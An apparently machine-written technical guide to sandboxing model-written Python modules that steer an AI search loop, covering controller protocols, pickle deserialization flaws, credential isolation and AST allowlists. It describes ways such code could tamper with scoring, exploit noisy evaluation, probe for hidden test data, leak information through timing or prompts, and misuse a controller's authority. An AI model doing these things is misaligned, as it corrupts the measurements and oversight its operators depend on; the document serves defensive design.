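# Sandboxing Restricted Python Modules That Steer an AI Agent's Search Loop

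## What a steering module does and what it must not be able to do

A program can use a language model to search for solutions to a problem. It asks the model for a candidate solution, runs it, scores it and asks again with the earlier results in the prompt, sometimes thousands of times. Researchers use this method to look for faster GPU code, better schedules and new mathematical constructions. The cycle of proposing, running, scoring and choosing what to try next is the search loop. In many systems, a person fixes the rule for choosing before the run starts. In some systems from 2026, a language model writes a short piece of Python that makes the choice. That code influences an expensive process, although possibly no human has read it.

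A common test problem in this field is to place 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In a small system for this problem, a language model writes candidate programs that compute packings. The scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, is the program around the model that builds the prompts, calls the model and any tools, and handles what comes back. The controller is the trusted part of the scaffold. It runs the loop, holds the credentials for the model service, makes the calls and keeps the records. The evaluator consists of the code, data and rules that turn each candidate's output into a score. Here, the code checks for overlaps and adds up the radii. The steering module is the restricted Python that gives the controller its next move. The proposer is the model or agent that writes the steering module and rewrites it from time to time.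 The same model may also write the candidate programs, but "proposer" refers only to its work on the steering module.

*PYTHALAB-MERA* (2026) describes a real controller of this kind in a system for coding agents. The model emits only text. The controller extracts the code, writes the file, runs the validators, records the outcome and decides whether to accept it.

### A running example

Suppose the circle-packing search has produced two candidate programs, A and B. A trial consists of one model call that revises a candidate and the scoring of that revision, where the best known packing scores 1. The steering module receives each candidate's trial count and mean score. It returns the candidate to revise next, called the parent, and the number of model calls to use on it.

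```python
import math

def choose(candidates):
    total = sum(c["trials"] for c in candidates)
    best, best_value = None, -1.0
    for c in candidates:
        bonus = 0.5 * math.sqrt(math.log(total) / c["trials"])
        if c["mean"] + bonus > best_value:
            best, best_value = c["id"], c["mean"] + bonus
    return best, 5
```

The value of candidate i is mean_i + c·√(ln N / n_i), where n_i is the number of trials for that candidate, N is the total number of trials over all candidates, and c sets the weight given to uncertainty. Rules of this form are called upper confidence bound (UCB) rules. The mean is higher for candidates that have done well, and the square root adds a bonus for those with few trials.

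Let c be 0.5. Candidate A has a mean of 0.62 over 20 trials and B has a mean of 0.58 over 5, so N is 25. A's bonus is about 0.20, so its value is about 0.82. B's bonus is about 0.40, so its value is about 0.98, and the module picks B despite its lower mean. If B's mean stayed at 0.58, two batches of five calls would bring it to 15 trials. Its value would then be just under A's, and the next batch would go to A.

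### Why designers use code instead of settings

The example above could be a table with two entries, c = 0.5 and five calls. Many systems work this way. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) describes a parent selection scheme with a single exploration probability. With that probability, the system draws a parent uniformly from its archive, and otherwise it uses a rule based on past performance.

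*TurboEvolve* (2026) argues that any constant number of candidate programs per model call is a "static compromise", too small when the search has stalled and too large when it is going well. *EvoAlloc* (2026) similarly argues that broad testing is informative early in a run, when outcomes are hard to predict and gains are frequent, but that the evaluation budget is later better used on fewer, stronger candidates. Both arguments support changing the numbers during a run. A slightly more complex table could also do that, but code becomes necessary when the form of the rule has to change.

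*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is built around that case. Its steering code returns a parent, the kind of change to request (a small refinement, a structural redesign or anything at all) and, optionally, other candidates to show the model as inspiration. If the best score improves by less than a threshold over a window of 10% of the total budget, a language model writes a new strategy. On a signal-processing task, the strategy began as uniform random choice, moved to refining the single best program, then to mixing programs that were strong on different objectives, then to a UCB rule with structural changes, and finally to small refinements. The final score was 34.1% higher than that of a baseline that kept choosing at random. Someone designing a settings table would have had to think of all those rules beforehand.

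The gains are uneven. In the full results of Liu and colleagues, plain random choice with Gemini 3.0 Pro beat the evolving strategy on a database-query task, with a mean of 0.738 against 0.728. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution or Illusion?* that the ranking of search strategies changes with the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one starting seed was best with forty. Most of the comparisons in *EvoX* use a single budget of 100 iterations, so their results may not hold at other budgets.

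*Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work to the running example. Its policy code looks at a tree of past attempts, selects a batch of nodes to extend in parallel, and ends the search by returning an empty batch. The policy is improved by replaying old searches. Because their outcomes are already recorded, a new policy can take a different path through the tree without new model calls. On a statistical fitting problem, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the evolving policy used 317 agent calls where a fixed policy used 550, and the resulting solver took 2,931 milliseconds on average instead of 3,587. The solver was faster on only one of the six test datasets and slower on the other five, so the saving in calls is easier to credit to the policy than the gain in speed.

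### The security policy

A steering module may decide:

- the parent, that is, which earlier attempt the model revises next;
- the prompt, including what kind of change to request and which past attempts to show;
- the allocation of model calls among candidates;
- when to stop, either on one branch or altogether.

It may not touch:

- the network, in any form;
- files other than the data that the controller hands it;
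- models: it may not load one or hold credentials for one, and can only ask the controller for a call (through an object known as a model proxy);
- the evaluator, including its test cases;
- the records of scores, trials and calls;
- its own limits on time, memory and spending.

The running example uses only part of the first list. It leaves the prompt to the controller, and it could stop the search by returning zero calls. It needs nothing from the second list, since it takes a few numbers and returns a name and an integer.

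The ban on a steering module setting its own limits matters even when nobody is cheating. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), a comparison of solvers written by language models, the models often put their own time caps into the solvers. These caps would have cut searches short without notice and spoiled the comparison, so the researchers forbade them in the prompt and imposed all time budgets from outside.

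Unlike a limit in the controller, a prohibition in a prompt has no effect on the code once it is running, though it may make violations rarer. The *Dream-RSI* policy requests a branch count and depth limit for the next search, and the runner checks both against hard maximums. For other rules, Zheng and colleagues rely on the prompt, where they instruct the proposer never to use unrevealed scores or hardcode the identifiers of winning attempts. *EvoX* likewise declares evaluation scores read-only in its prompt.

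The last four prohibitions guard against tampering, which means changing how results are produced, scored, selected or recorded so that they no longer measure what they should. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) found tampering in real runs of several agents, often in the line of versions that led to the best one.

### What self-improving scaffolds leave editable

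The same division between editable and fixed parts appears in 2026 work on agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model works through a set of tasks, groups its failures by cause and proposes small changes to the scaffold. The changes are limited to declared points in one definition file, such as instructions, tools, checks before finishing, error recovery and a cap on tool messages. The model's weights, the evaluator, the budget and the test protocol stay fixed, so the researchers can attribute a change in the results to the edit.

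The tasks are split into a held-in set and a held-out set, and the proposer receives evidence only from the held-in tasks. The system accepts an edit only if the number of passes falls on neither set and rises on at least one. An edit that gains ten passes on one set but loses one on the other is therefore rejected.

All nine final scaffolds, one for each pairing of three models with three benchmarks, beat their starting points on both parts of the benchmark. With the model MiniMax M2.5, the overall pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 42.2% to 53.9%. Some of the other gains are tiny. GLM-5 went from 48.5% to 50.0% on the held-out part of a software-repair benchmark, which is one more pass in 66 attempts (33 tasks, each tried twice). The acceptance rule also uses results on the held-out tasks in every round, so good final scores on them partly reflect selection.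 A stricter held-out set would have to be kept out of that rule, and neither the proposer nor the steering module could see or query its cases during the search.

Xu (2026) objects in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* that declared edit points leave no room for mechanisms their designer did not foresee. His agent may change any file of its scaffold, but not the thin execution interface that calls the model, executes commands and records the run. A new version must stay within a budget of added lines (500 in the first iteration, 100 by the fifth) and complete one task with a mock model, but it need not score better than the old one. Two of the four models gained about five points on held-out tasks, while the scaffold that GPT-5.6 Luna evolved ended up scoring lower than the 49-line scaffold it started from. For the evaluations, Xu added reference answers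 and grading tests to the environment only after the agent had finished.

So even the permissive design keeps the model calls, the records and the grading outside the agent's control. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) makes a general recommendation to keep grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. Xu's objection is weaker for a steering module. An agent's scaffold may need mechanisms that nobody has thought of yet, but a steering module has to return a choice, which it can compute by any method without wider access.

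### Some Python and operating-system basics

Before running Python source, the interpreter parses it into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a tree of statements and expressions, and compiles the tree into bytecode, the simpler instructions it executes. In the running example, `math.log(total)` becomes a call node containing a lookup of `log` on `math` and the name `total`. A checker can walk through the tree before the code runs and reject, for example, every import except `math`.

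Everything in Python is an object, including functions, modules and classes. An attribute is a named link from an object to something else. For example, `math.log` links the module `math` to its logarithm function. Objects also have attributes that the programmer didn't write, such as a link to their own class, and code can sometimes follow these links to reach things it was never given. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026), which describes an agent that answers questions about medicines partly by writing small programs, notes that even in the agent's restricted version of Python, an attacker could in principle follow such links back into the host program.

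A process is a running program with its own memory. It must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, contact another machine or start a second program. This applies to Python code too, however oddly it is written, so the kernel can block a network connection without analyzing the code. The running example needs little from the kernel: some memory, its input and a way to return its answer.

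### Three assumptions about the code

The safeguards a steering module needs depend on what designers assume about its code, and the mildest assumption is that it is merely buggy. The running example divides by zero when a new candidate has no trials, and another module might loop forever or return a candidate that does not exist. To handle such bugs, the controller needs to run the module in a separate process (the worker), limit its time and memory, check every answer against the list of candidates and the remaining budget, and keep a default choice for when the module fails. Source checks are useful too, because nobody has written the bugs to evade them.

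*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), in which language models write code that builds small neural networks, explicitly assumes a "non-adversarial writer" who might read data or embed a table by accident. Its defences are an import allowlist and a separate process in an empty directory with a time limit. *SPEAR* (2026), a prompt optimiser, also assumes a trusted model and states that its sandbox would not hold against an adversary.

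Suppose the proposer writes hundreds of steering modules and the controller keeps whichever one leads to the highest score. If the scoring has a weakness, the surviving modules will tend to be those that exploit it, even if nobody intended this. For example, suppose the search reports the best single score it has seen, and each scoring carries normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 25 scorings, a program whose true score is 0.62 will show a best score of about 0.72 on average. A module that uses all its calls on near-identical revisions of one program will then appear to make progress while returning only a parent and a number, as the policy allows. Confining the process does not prevent this. The remedies are fresh scoring of the winner, a held-out set, an evaluator that the module cannot reach or query at will, and an audit of what changed between versions.

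Finally, the code may be written to achieve a sandbox escape, gaining an ability the sandbox was meant to deny, even if the model that wrote it is not malicious. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which has a language model write functions for analysing DNA and RNA sequences, notes that its prompts contain rows of the user's data, so a doctored input file could let an attacker run code. The system inspects the syntax tree, compiles that same tree and removes most built-in functions. Its documentation says that these measures make casual misuse difficult, but that only process isolation, which the system does not attempt, stops a patient adversary. Hostile code calls for confinement by the operating system, a worker that holds no credentials or test data, and a controller that treats every message from the worker as untrusted.

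These protections are cumulative. Even a process that can withstand an attack needs sound scoring, because noise can raise a harmless module's score. When a language model writes the code and a score selects it, assuming that bugs are the only risk is too generous. If outside text, such as web pages, user files or the output of candidate programs, can reach the proposer's prompt, the designers should also plan for hostile code.

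## Passing decisions and model calls through a trusted controller

A steering module only turns a few numbers into a choice, so its worker needs only a channel for short messages to and from the controller. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, treats a language model's reply to its scaffold as "a request, not a decision". The same rule suits the output of code that a language model wrote.

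### One cycle of the protocol

Suppose the circle-packing run has a budget of 28 model calls. Candidate A has used 20 and candidate B has used 5, leaving 3. The proposer has also changed the last line of the steering module to request four calls instead of five.

The controller begins by serialising the search state, which means turning it into a sequence of bytes. It uses JSON, a text format for numbers, strings, true and false, null, lists and tables of named fields:

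```json
{"candidates": [{"id": "A", "trials": 20, "mean": 0.62},
                {"id": "B", "trials": 5, "mean": 0.58}]}
```

The controller should build this message field by field. Its internal record also holds source code, file locations and perhaps held-out scores, and copying the record and then deleting the sensitive parts could easily leave some of them in.

The controller prefixes the message with its length and writes both to a pipe, which carries bytes between two processes. In the worker, a small driver reads the message and calls `choose`, which returns B and 4. The driver writes back `{"parent": "B", "calls": 4}`. The module runs in the same process as the driver and could alter it, so the controller must treat every byte from the worker as if the module had written it.

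The reply also starts with its length, so the controller can drop an oversized one before reading the rest. *Exploring Structures in Physics Problems* (2026), which tests model-written functions against brute-force results, uses a simpler arrangement. The worker reads a JSON list of calls from standard input and returns one specially marked line on standard output. The marker separates the answer from whatever else the code prints. That is adequate for the cooperative proposer the paper assumes, but a length prefix on a separate pipe does not depend on what the code prints to standard output.

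Next, the controller checks the reply against a schema, a description of the permitted fields, types and ranges.

```python
def check(reply, known_ids, calls_left):
    if type(reply) is not dict or set(reply) != {"parent", "calls"}:
        return None
    parent, calls = reply["parent"], reply["calls"]
    if type(parent) is not str or parent not in known_ids:
        return None
    if type(calls) is not int or calls < 0:
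        return None
    return parent, min(calls, calls_left)
```

The type tests must be strict because looser ones would let invalid values through. Python's JSON reader accepts NaN ("not a number") by default, and a check for values above a limit won't catch it because comparing NaN with any number this way returns false. If the controller subtracted a negative number of calls, it would increase the balance.

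Here the module requests 4 calls when 3 remain, so `check` returns B and 3. The controller records both the request and the grant, and subtracts 3 from the balance before making the first call, so that the record still shows the calls as used if it crashes halfway. It then gets three revisions of B from the model, passes them to the evaluator and stores the scores. The balance is now zero, so the search ends.

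The controller trims a number that is too large instead of rejecting the whole reply. This is reasonable because `choose` never receives the remaining budget, so an oversized request doesn't point to a fault. An unknown parent or a missing field does point to a fault, so in those cases `check` returns `None` and the controller uses its default choice.

Retries complicate the count because a request can time out after the provider has billed it, so three revisions can use four billed calls. Joshi treats counting each billed request exactly once as an invariant and tests his own scaffold for it. In the running example, this means counting requests sent to the provider rather than useful answers received.

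### Why the messages should not use pickle

Python's pickle format can carry almost any Python object, which makes it convenient for sending results between processes. A pickle consists of instructions for rebuilding objects, and these can include function calls. The Python documentation warns that a malicious pickle can run arbitrary code when a program loads it, and suggests JSON for untrusted data.

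If the controller unpickled the worker's reply, code chosen by the module could escape the worker's confinement and run inside the controller, next to the credentials and the score records. The schema check couldn't prevent this, because it runs only after unpickling has built the objects. Designers can also use pickle without meaning to, because Python's `multiprocessing` module pickles objects put on its queues. The Python documentation suggests signing pickles to detect tampering, but that doesn't help here because the legitimate sender is the untrusted worker.

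This flaw has occurred in smolagents, a widely used library for agents that act by writing Python. The CVE Program's public catalogue of software flaws lists it as *Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025). The library's remote executors ran generated code on another machine or service and used pickle to exchange values with it. Security vendors disagree about which versions are affected. Kodem's *CVE-2025-14931* lists every version up to 1.23.0 and no fix, while Aikido's *smolagents is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) lists only 1.24.0 as affected and 1.25.0 as the fix. It is safest to treat every version before 1.25.0 as vulnerable. According to Aikido, the fixed version labels each message as safe or pickled, rejects unlabelled messages and turns pickle off by default. Applications that turn pickle back on are exposed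 to the same risk again.

### Live objects and message channels

The easiest way to give generated code access to a model is to pass it a client object. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) does this in a system where a coding agent rewrites scaffolds to improve accuracy and safety and reduce token use. Each scaffold is a Python class whose constructor receives the client. A source check bans many modules and functions. The sandbox allows 200 model calls and 100,000 tokens, and it clears all environment variables except the program search path.

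If such a client sends its own network requests, the key must be in the process that runs the generated code. Clearing the environment variables does not remove the key from memory, so safety depends on blocking every route to it from the client object, and Python objects have many links to other objects. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, which identifies this risk for its own agent, places a proxy between the generated program and the real object.

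Objects that the module returns to the controller can also cause trouble. A live object passed within one process may belong to a class that the module defined, with its own comparison methods, so checking whether `calls` is below the limit could run the module's code. A parsed JSON reply avoids this because it contains only plain values.

With a message channel, the module may still call a method on an object, but the method is a stub that writes a request to the pipe and waits for an answer. Code that follows the stub's references can therefore reach only the worker's own memory. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the model Claude inspects and edits neural networks in a Python session that works this way. The session contains only stubs for the functions that run a game or a network, and a parent process checks the budget, does the work and returns a summary.

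*Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) limits a program's communication with its host to a single function. A language model writes the program in Rust, and the system compiles it to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format. The program has no ambient authority, meaning it has none of the permissions that an ordinary process inherits by default from whoever started it. To reach anything outside, it uses the function to pass the host an endpoint identifier, serialised arguments and a label for reading or writing. The host can log and check every request at that point.

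An interface with more methods needs more rules. In *HarnessTTT* (2026), which improves scaffolds for scientific search, generated tools receive an object with about a dozen methods. One runs a full evaluation, which counts toward a fixed limit. Another evaluates on a subsample, using roughly an eighth of the resources, and has a separate limit. Without the separate limit, a tool could keep learning about scores indefinitely through subsample evaluations.

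### The design of Evolution Under Fire

*Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller and worker in unusual detail. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. A language model repeatedly rewrites the agent's scaffold to resist these attacks while still completing the user's tasks.

Each candidate scaffold is a directory of Python modules, prompts and helper code, with a small manifest that names its entry point. The entry point has one method that sets up the conversation and another that takes the conversation so far, a model proxy and descriptions of the available tools, and returns the next assistant message. Everything between input and output can change, so a candidate may include planners, critics or its own memory.

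One model, the Diagnoser, reads past executions through bounded read and search operations. A second, the Expander, submits up to 256 file writes or deletions. The controller applies them to a copy of one parent directory and checks the result before any of it runs. A package may contain at most 128 files and 64 directories, with no file over 1 MiB and no more than 4 MiB in total.

The controller also rejects links, special files, paths that lead out of the directory, version-control data and generated bytecode. A link could point to a file outside the package, which the controller might then open with its own permissions. Bytecode could run without appearing in the source that a checker reads. In some runs, a further check rejects source that contains benchmark identifiers or copied attack text. The controller then makes the package read-only. Its archive keeps the changes, the parent's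 identity and a digest. The digest is a short fingerprint of the contents that an auditor can use to confirm which version ran.

Each episode (one attempt at one task) gets a separate worker. Before loading the package, the worker applies two Linux mechanisms: Landlock, which restricts file access, and seccomp, which restricts system calls. The worker has no credentials or network access, cannot start processes or threads, and can read only its package and Python's standard library.

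Model calls go to the controller as length-prefixed messages. The candidate calls `model.complete(messages, tool_names)`, and the controller validates the tool names, makes the real request and charges for it. The candidate receives the tools' descriptions but never their code. It can return a tool call, which the benchmark's runner executes.

An episode allows 16 steps and 16 model calls. Calls for planning, criticism, verification or retries inside the candidate all count toward the 16, so a scaffold that consults a critic at each step can take only eight steps. If these internal roles had a separate limit, the search would tend to favour scaffolds that make more calls. Wang and colleagues apply the same rule to competing defences on one of their two benchmarks. One of these defences, Progent, first has a model write an access policy, and that call counts toward its 16.

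The same rule applies in the running example. If the steering module could call the model to judge whether A or B looks more promising, doing so would use one of the three remaining calls, and a request for four revisions would then yield two.

The controller also needs a rule for handling failures. When a running candidate crashes or exceeds its request limit, Wang and colleagues count the failure against it. If a worker fails to start, they retry it up to three times, because the machine may be the cause. Problems with the provider's account stop the scheduler but don't count against the candidate, so its result doesn't depend on whether it ran during an outage. *Same Fix, Different Weights* restores the budget for every call that raises an error. This is risky with an untrusted module, because if the module can trigger an error after a call has revealed something, it gets the information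 without using any of its budget.

With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 attacked episodes, the selected scaffold reduced successful attacks from 282 to 17 and increased the user tasks completed under attack from 202 to 219. However, when the attackers' goals were given as legitimate user requests, it completed only 25 of 28, while the original completed all 28. The narrow interface evidently still allowed useful designs. These experiments do not measure how well the worker was confined, because the attacks targeted the agent's task and not the sandbox.

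A fixed scheduler in the controller still chooses which scaffold to extend. A steering module would make that choice instead, but it could run in the same kind of worker and use the same messages.

### Keeping models out of the worker

A steering module that loaded its own model could run inference that the controller neither counts nor records, so two searches with the same nominal budget would no longer be comparable. To prevent this, a designer has to remove the model weights, the means of running them efficiently and any direct connection to a service that runs models.

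A sandbox can leave model weights readable by accident. The first sandbox profile in *Same Fix, Different Weights* denied access only to the project's repository. Preparations for a later experiment revealed that the code could still read the Hugging Face cache, a folder of downloaded models, including the base Gemma model that the experiment used. The revised profile denied access to the whole home directory and re-allowed only what the session needed. An audit of the earlier transcripts found no file access by Claude's code, so the mistake seems to have had no effect.

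The worker in *Evolution Under Fire* avoids the problem by starting from nothing and adding the package and the standard library. That leaves out PyTorch and similar libraries for running models. Model files are also a hazard for any process that loads them, because several machine-learning file formats use pickle, as the Linux news site LWN points out.

Credentials often sit in environment variables, which a child process inherits by default. *ExecuGraph* (2026), a system that generates backend code, withholds them, including its Hugging Face token, from the process that runs that code. Less obviously, credentials can also leak through memory. On Linux, a program can create a worker by forking, which gives the child a copy of everything in the parent's memory. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports symbolic-regression runs in which generated code ran in a forked child of a process that held the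 current test data. A key held by the parent would be copied in the same way. The controller should therefore start a new interpreter for the worker and pass it only a short list of permitted variables. In *Operon-S1* (2026), a system for biomedical agents, keys exist only in the process that acts as the controller.

Removing accelerators such as GPUs from the sandbox helps prevent code from running larger models there. Small models run well enough on an ordinary processor, so this measure is not enough by itself. *QDA* (2026) has an agent search for ways to store a language model's weights in fewer bits, a task that needs a lot of GPU time. The agent's sandbox has no GPU and no network access except to the model service. The agent submits GPU jobs to a queue outside the sandbox, and a supervisor checks and logs each tool call.

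The controller must also choose which model answers calls sent through the proxy. The `model.complete` call in *Evolution Under Fire* has no field for a model's name, so a candidate cannot request a stronger one. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into programs that are cheap to run, lets each agent call only the model under evaluation and counts those calls against a budget of five million tokens. The restriction to one model is meant to stop newer agents from scoring higher merely because they can call more models.

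A single proxy can also expose unexpected model calls. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) sends all model traffic through one logging proxy, including the calls that coding agents make to secondary models. The logs helped the researchers diagnose hidden traffic to an internal safety model.

A module could still contain weights in its own source. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, writing out 13,586 weights as text took 38,000 to 91,000 characters, depending on the format, or about 2.8 to 6.7 characters per weight. At that rate, the 4 MiB limit in *Evolution Under Fire* has room for about 0.6 to 1.5 million weights, and a binary encoding would fit more. The limit therefore allows small networks but keeps out language models, since even Gemma 3 270M, a very small one, has about 270 million weights.

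A steering module can have a much tighter limit. The running example is under 500 characters. A 16 KiB cap would leave ample space for more elaborate rules but hold at most about 2,400 to 5,900 weights as text. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* also flags source with more than 1,000 numeric literals, and 14 of 3,719 submitted networks exceeded that threshold. The count misses numbers generated by a formula or stored in a string, so the cap on total size is more dependable.

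### What a module can still compute

These limits don't prevent a module from containing a learned function. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), a language model writes every weight of another model by hand, without training. It delivers text files and a build script that uses formulas and loops to turn those files into weights. Such code doesn't load an existing model.

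On a smaller scale, the proposer could study the records of earlier searches and write a rule such as value = 0.6·mean + 0.3·recent gain + 0.1/trials. If it chose the coefficients to fit those records, the rule is a learned function with three parameters. The 0.5 in the running example could have been fitted the same way, since a source check cannot distinguish fitted coefficients from guessed ones.

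Hiding a larger network may bring little benefit. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, language models had to play new games either by writing the weights of a fixed network with about 57,000 parameters or by writing ordinary Python. With feedback, the best model's networks solved 56% of the episodes on held-out levels, while the Python programs of the four strongest models solved 97–100%. When the models could design their own networks, the results were in effect programs in another notation, with 93% of the parameters exactly zero and 90% of the rest small integers or powers of two.

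A short program can express the games' rules, but the paper acknowledges that other tasks may differ. Choosing a parent based on a few counts and means looks more like the games, so plain code will probably work as well as a network.

A small learned function in the module makes no outside calls, and the worker's limits apply to it as they do to any other code. Its main danger is memorisation, because coefficients or tables fitted to particular tasks can make a module look good on those tasks alone. A size limit reduces memorisation, and a held-out set of tasks can reveal it.

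### Acting on returned values

The schema in the running example covers two simple fields. A more capable module might also write part of the prompt, which the security policy permits, but no schema can check how that text will affect the model's behavior. The controller can limit the text's length and insert it into the prompt as text, but should never use it as a command or a file path. The controller should look up the parent name the module returns in its own table and use the matching entry.

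The reply format should omit some fields entirely, such as `score`. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a system for long automated research runs in which an evaluator runs each submitted program in isolation and accepts only a bounded output format. A separate trusted process computes the metric, and the program's output never counts as a score. If a steering module's reply contained a `score` field, the check above would reject the whole reply.

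A module can also cause the controller to misuse its greater authority, a problem security researchers call the confused deputy. Suppose the proxy let the module attach a document to a prompt by giving its web address. The worker has no network access, but the controller would fetch the document, possibly from a service that only programs on the controller's machine can reach.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a guard for making such requests safely. The guard looks up the host name once. It refuses addresses on the machine itself, on private networks and at the cloud service where a virtual machine can obtain credentials, unless a token expressly permits them. It then connects only to the addresses it has checked, so a later change to where the name points cannot redirect the connection. The outgoing proxy in *Operon-S1* also refuses local and private addresses,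 which keeps agents from reaching a model server on the same host. A steering module does not need to specify addresses, so its messages should have no field for them.

A module may also be able to use the model behind the proxy to do things its sandbox forbids. If the model has a web search tool that runs on the provider's servers, a module without network access can obtain web pages by asking for them in a prompt. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* turns off its agents' web search by default, in addition to isolating their containers. The controller should set the model's list of tools itself and leave it empty for a steering module.

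### Leaks through prompts and error messages

Each prompt is sent off the machine to the model provider and is usually logged along the way. If the module helps write prompts, anything in the search state can end up in them. The state should therefore contain nothing that the provider, or the model that writes the candidates, should not see.

Error messages carry information in the other direction. An evaluator's error may include the expected answer to a test, and a provider's error may include account details. The audit in *AgenticEvolve* found that generated code had tried to read data it was not meant to see, in one case by guessing three possible locations of the training file. After each attempt, the agent noted that no output had come back and continued the search. The developers then restricted what the agent sees when an evaluation fails and began checking the code before loading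 it.

Wang and colleagues sanitise provider messages before storing them, and redact anything that looks like a secret before their Diagnoser can read it. But redaction is hard to get right. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, an automated procedure removed solvers and held-out levels from the source code of 20 game families, and agents that reviewed the result found leaks or broken code in 18 of them. Using a short list of fixed error codes, such as "budget exhausted" or "model unavailable", avoids having to clean up free text. The full error can go to a log that neither the module nor the proposer can read.

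Even valid replies carry some information. With two possible parents and zero to three calls, the running example can send eight different replies, or three bits per round. A prompt field of 2,000 characters can carry thousands of bits. The timing of a reply or a deliberate failure can carry additional information. The prompt in *Stateless Language Agents* forbids agents from encoding information about inputs in timing, failures or patterns of tool calls. The system also tests candidates on fresh, unpredictable cases, which helps whatever the channel because knowing the old cases does not supply the answers to new ones.

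## Checking the source code before it runs with an AST allowlist

The controller checks a steering module's replies only after the module has run. Before it runs, a source check parses the module into an AST and accepts it only if everything in the tree is on an allowlist that a person wrote beforehand. Parsing doesn't run the code, so a rejected module never executes. The check also treats every module the same way, including the five-hundredth, which probably nobody will read.

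### The acceptance rule

The checker parses the source into a syntax tree and visits every node. Each node stores its contents in named fields, such as a function definition's name, parameters, body and decorators (functions that Python applies to it on loading). Some fields hold further nodes and others hold plain text. The checker has to cover both, because Python stores function names, parameter names and the names of imported modules as text, which a check of name nodes alone would miss.

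To state the rule exactly, let

- K be the permitted node types, and F(k) the fields that type k had when the list's author reviewed it;
- M be the permitted modules, and A the permitted pairs of a module and one of its attributes;
- B be the permitted built-in functions;
- D be the names that the source itself defines as functions, parameters or variables.

The checker accepts the source exactly when it parses and meets six conditions:

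1. For every node n in the tree, type(n) ∈ K and fields(n) = F(type(n)).
2. Every import names a module in M and does not rename it.
3. Every attribute expression has the form m.a with (m, a) ∈ A, and only reads the attribute.
4. Every name that the code reads is in D ∪ B ∪ M.
5. No name in D starts with an underscore or matches a module in M or any Python built-in, whether or not that built-in is in B.
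6. The top level contains only imports and function definitions without decorators or default values, and one of the functions is `choose`, with a single parameter.

Condition 5 closes a gap in condition 4 that arises because D covers the whole module, while a Python variable exists only within its own function. Without condition 5, a variable called `open` in one function would put that name in D, and another function could then use the name to reach the built-in that opens files. Condition 6 checks the entry point and ensures that loading the module only imports `math` and defines functions.

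After the last check, the same program compiles the tree it has just inspected:

```python
tree = ast.parse(source)
for node in ast.walk(tree):
    if node._fields != FIELDS.get(type(node).__name__):
        raise Rejected(type(node).__name__)
# conditions 2 to 6 go here
code = compile(tree, "steering_module", "exec")
```

If the worker parsed the source text again, it could get a different program from the one the checker accepted, either because the file had changed since the check or because the worker used a different Python version.

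Python's documentation warns that parsing a sufficiently large or complex string can crash the interpreter, because the compiler has a limited stack depth. The source should therefore pass a size check before parsing. It is also sensible to parse in the worker's trusted start-up code, where a crash would take down only that worker and not the controller.

### The running example under the rule

In the running example, M contains only `math`, and A contains `math.log` and `math.sqrt`. B contains `abs`, `len`, `max`, `min`, `range` and `sum`. The module uses 28 node types, counting small ones such as the division operator. K contains those 28 and a few more for ordinary arithmetic, comparisons and calls.

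The source imports only `math`, and its only attribute expressions are the two in A. It defines seven names, none of which matches a built-in: `choose`, `candidates`, `total`, `c`, `best`, `best_value` and `bonus`. The code also reads `sum`, which is in B, and `math`, which is in M. Expressions such as `c["trials"]` look up table entries, not attributes, so condition 3 does not apply. The top level contains only the import and `choose`, and the checker accepts the module.

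Barring interpreter bugs, an accepted module cannot reach a file or the network. Its input is plain data from JSON, and all its other values come from constants, listed functions or calculations with these and the input. Every call, however indirect, therefore runs either a listed function or one the module defines. This argument fails if the driver passes in a live object such as a model client. Condition 3 would then have to allow the extra attributes the module needs to use that object.

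The proposer might well have written the same policy more compactly:

```python
import math

def choose(candidates):
    total = sum(c["trials"] for c in candidates)
    best = max(candidates, key=lambda c: c["mean"]
               + 0.5 * math.sqrt(math.log(total) / c["trials"]))
    return best["id"], 5
```

For the data in the example, this version also returns B and 5. The checker rejects it because K does not include the node type for `lambda`, which creates a small unnamed function. This `lambda` isn't dangerous, since the checker would inspect the nodes in its body anyway. The designer could add the type to K after thinking it through, but until then the proposer has to write the loop.

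Checks on the tree can also catch ordinary bugs. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) applies 29 static checks to control heuristics written by language models. Only six concern security. Others look for missing return statements, outputs outside the permitted range and unguarded divisions. A division check would flag the running example, which fails when a candidate has no trials. Another check, for state in global variables, caught a heuristic in one run that stored its feedback loop's state that way. Hidden state in a steering module would make its decisions hard to reproduce from the controller's records. Condition 6 rules out global variables set at the top level, K can leave out the `global` statement, and condition 3 stops a module from storing values on its own function object.

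### Allowlists and denylists

Leaving something harmless off an allowlist makes the checker reject a good program, which someone will notice, but leaving something dangerous off a denylist may go unnoticed because the checker accepts the bad program. A denylist of modules can also become outdated when someone installs a new package. For example, the checker would accept a program that imports a networking package installed after the denylist was written.

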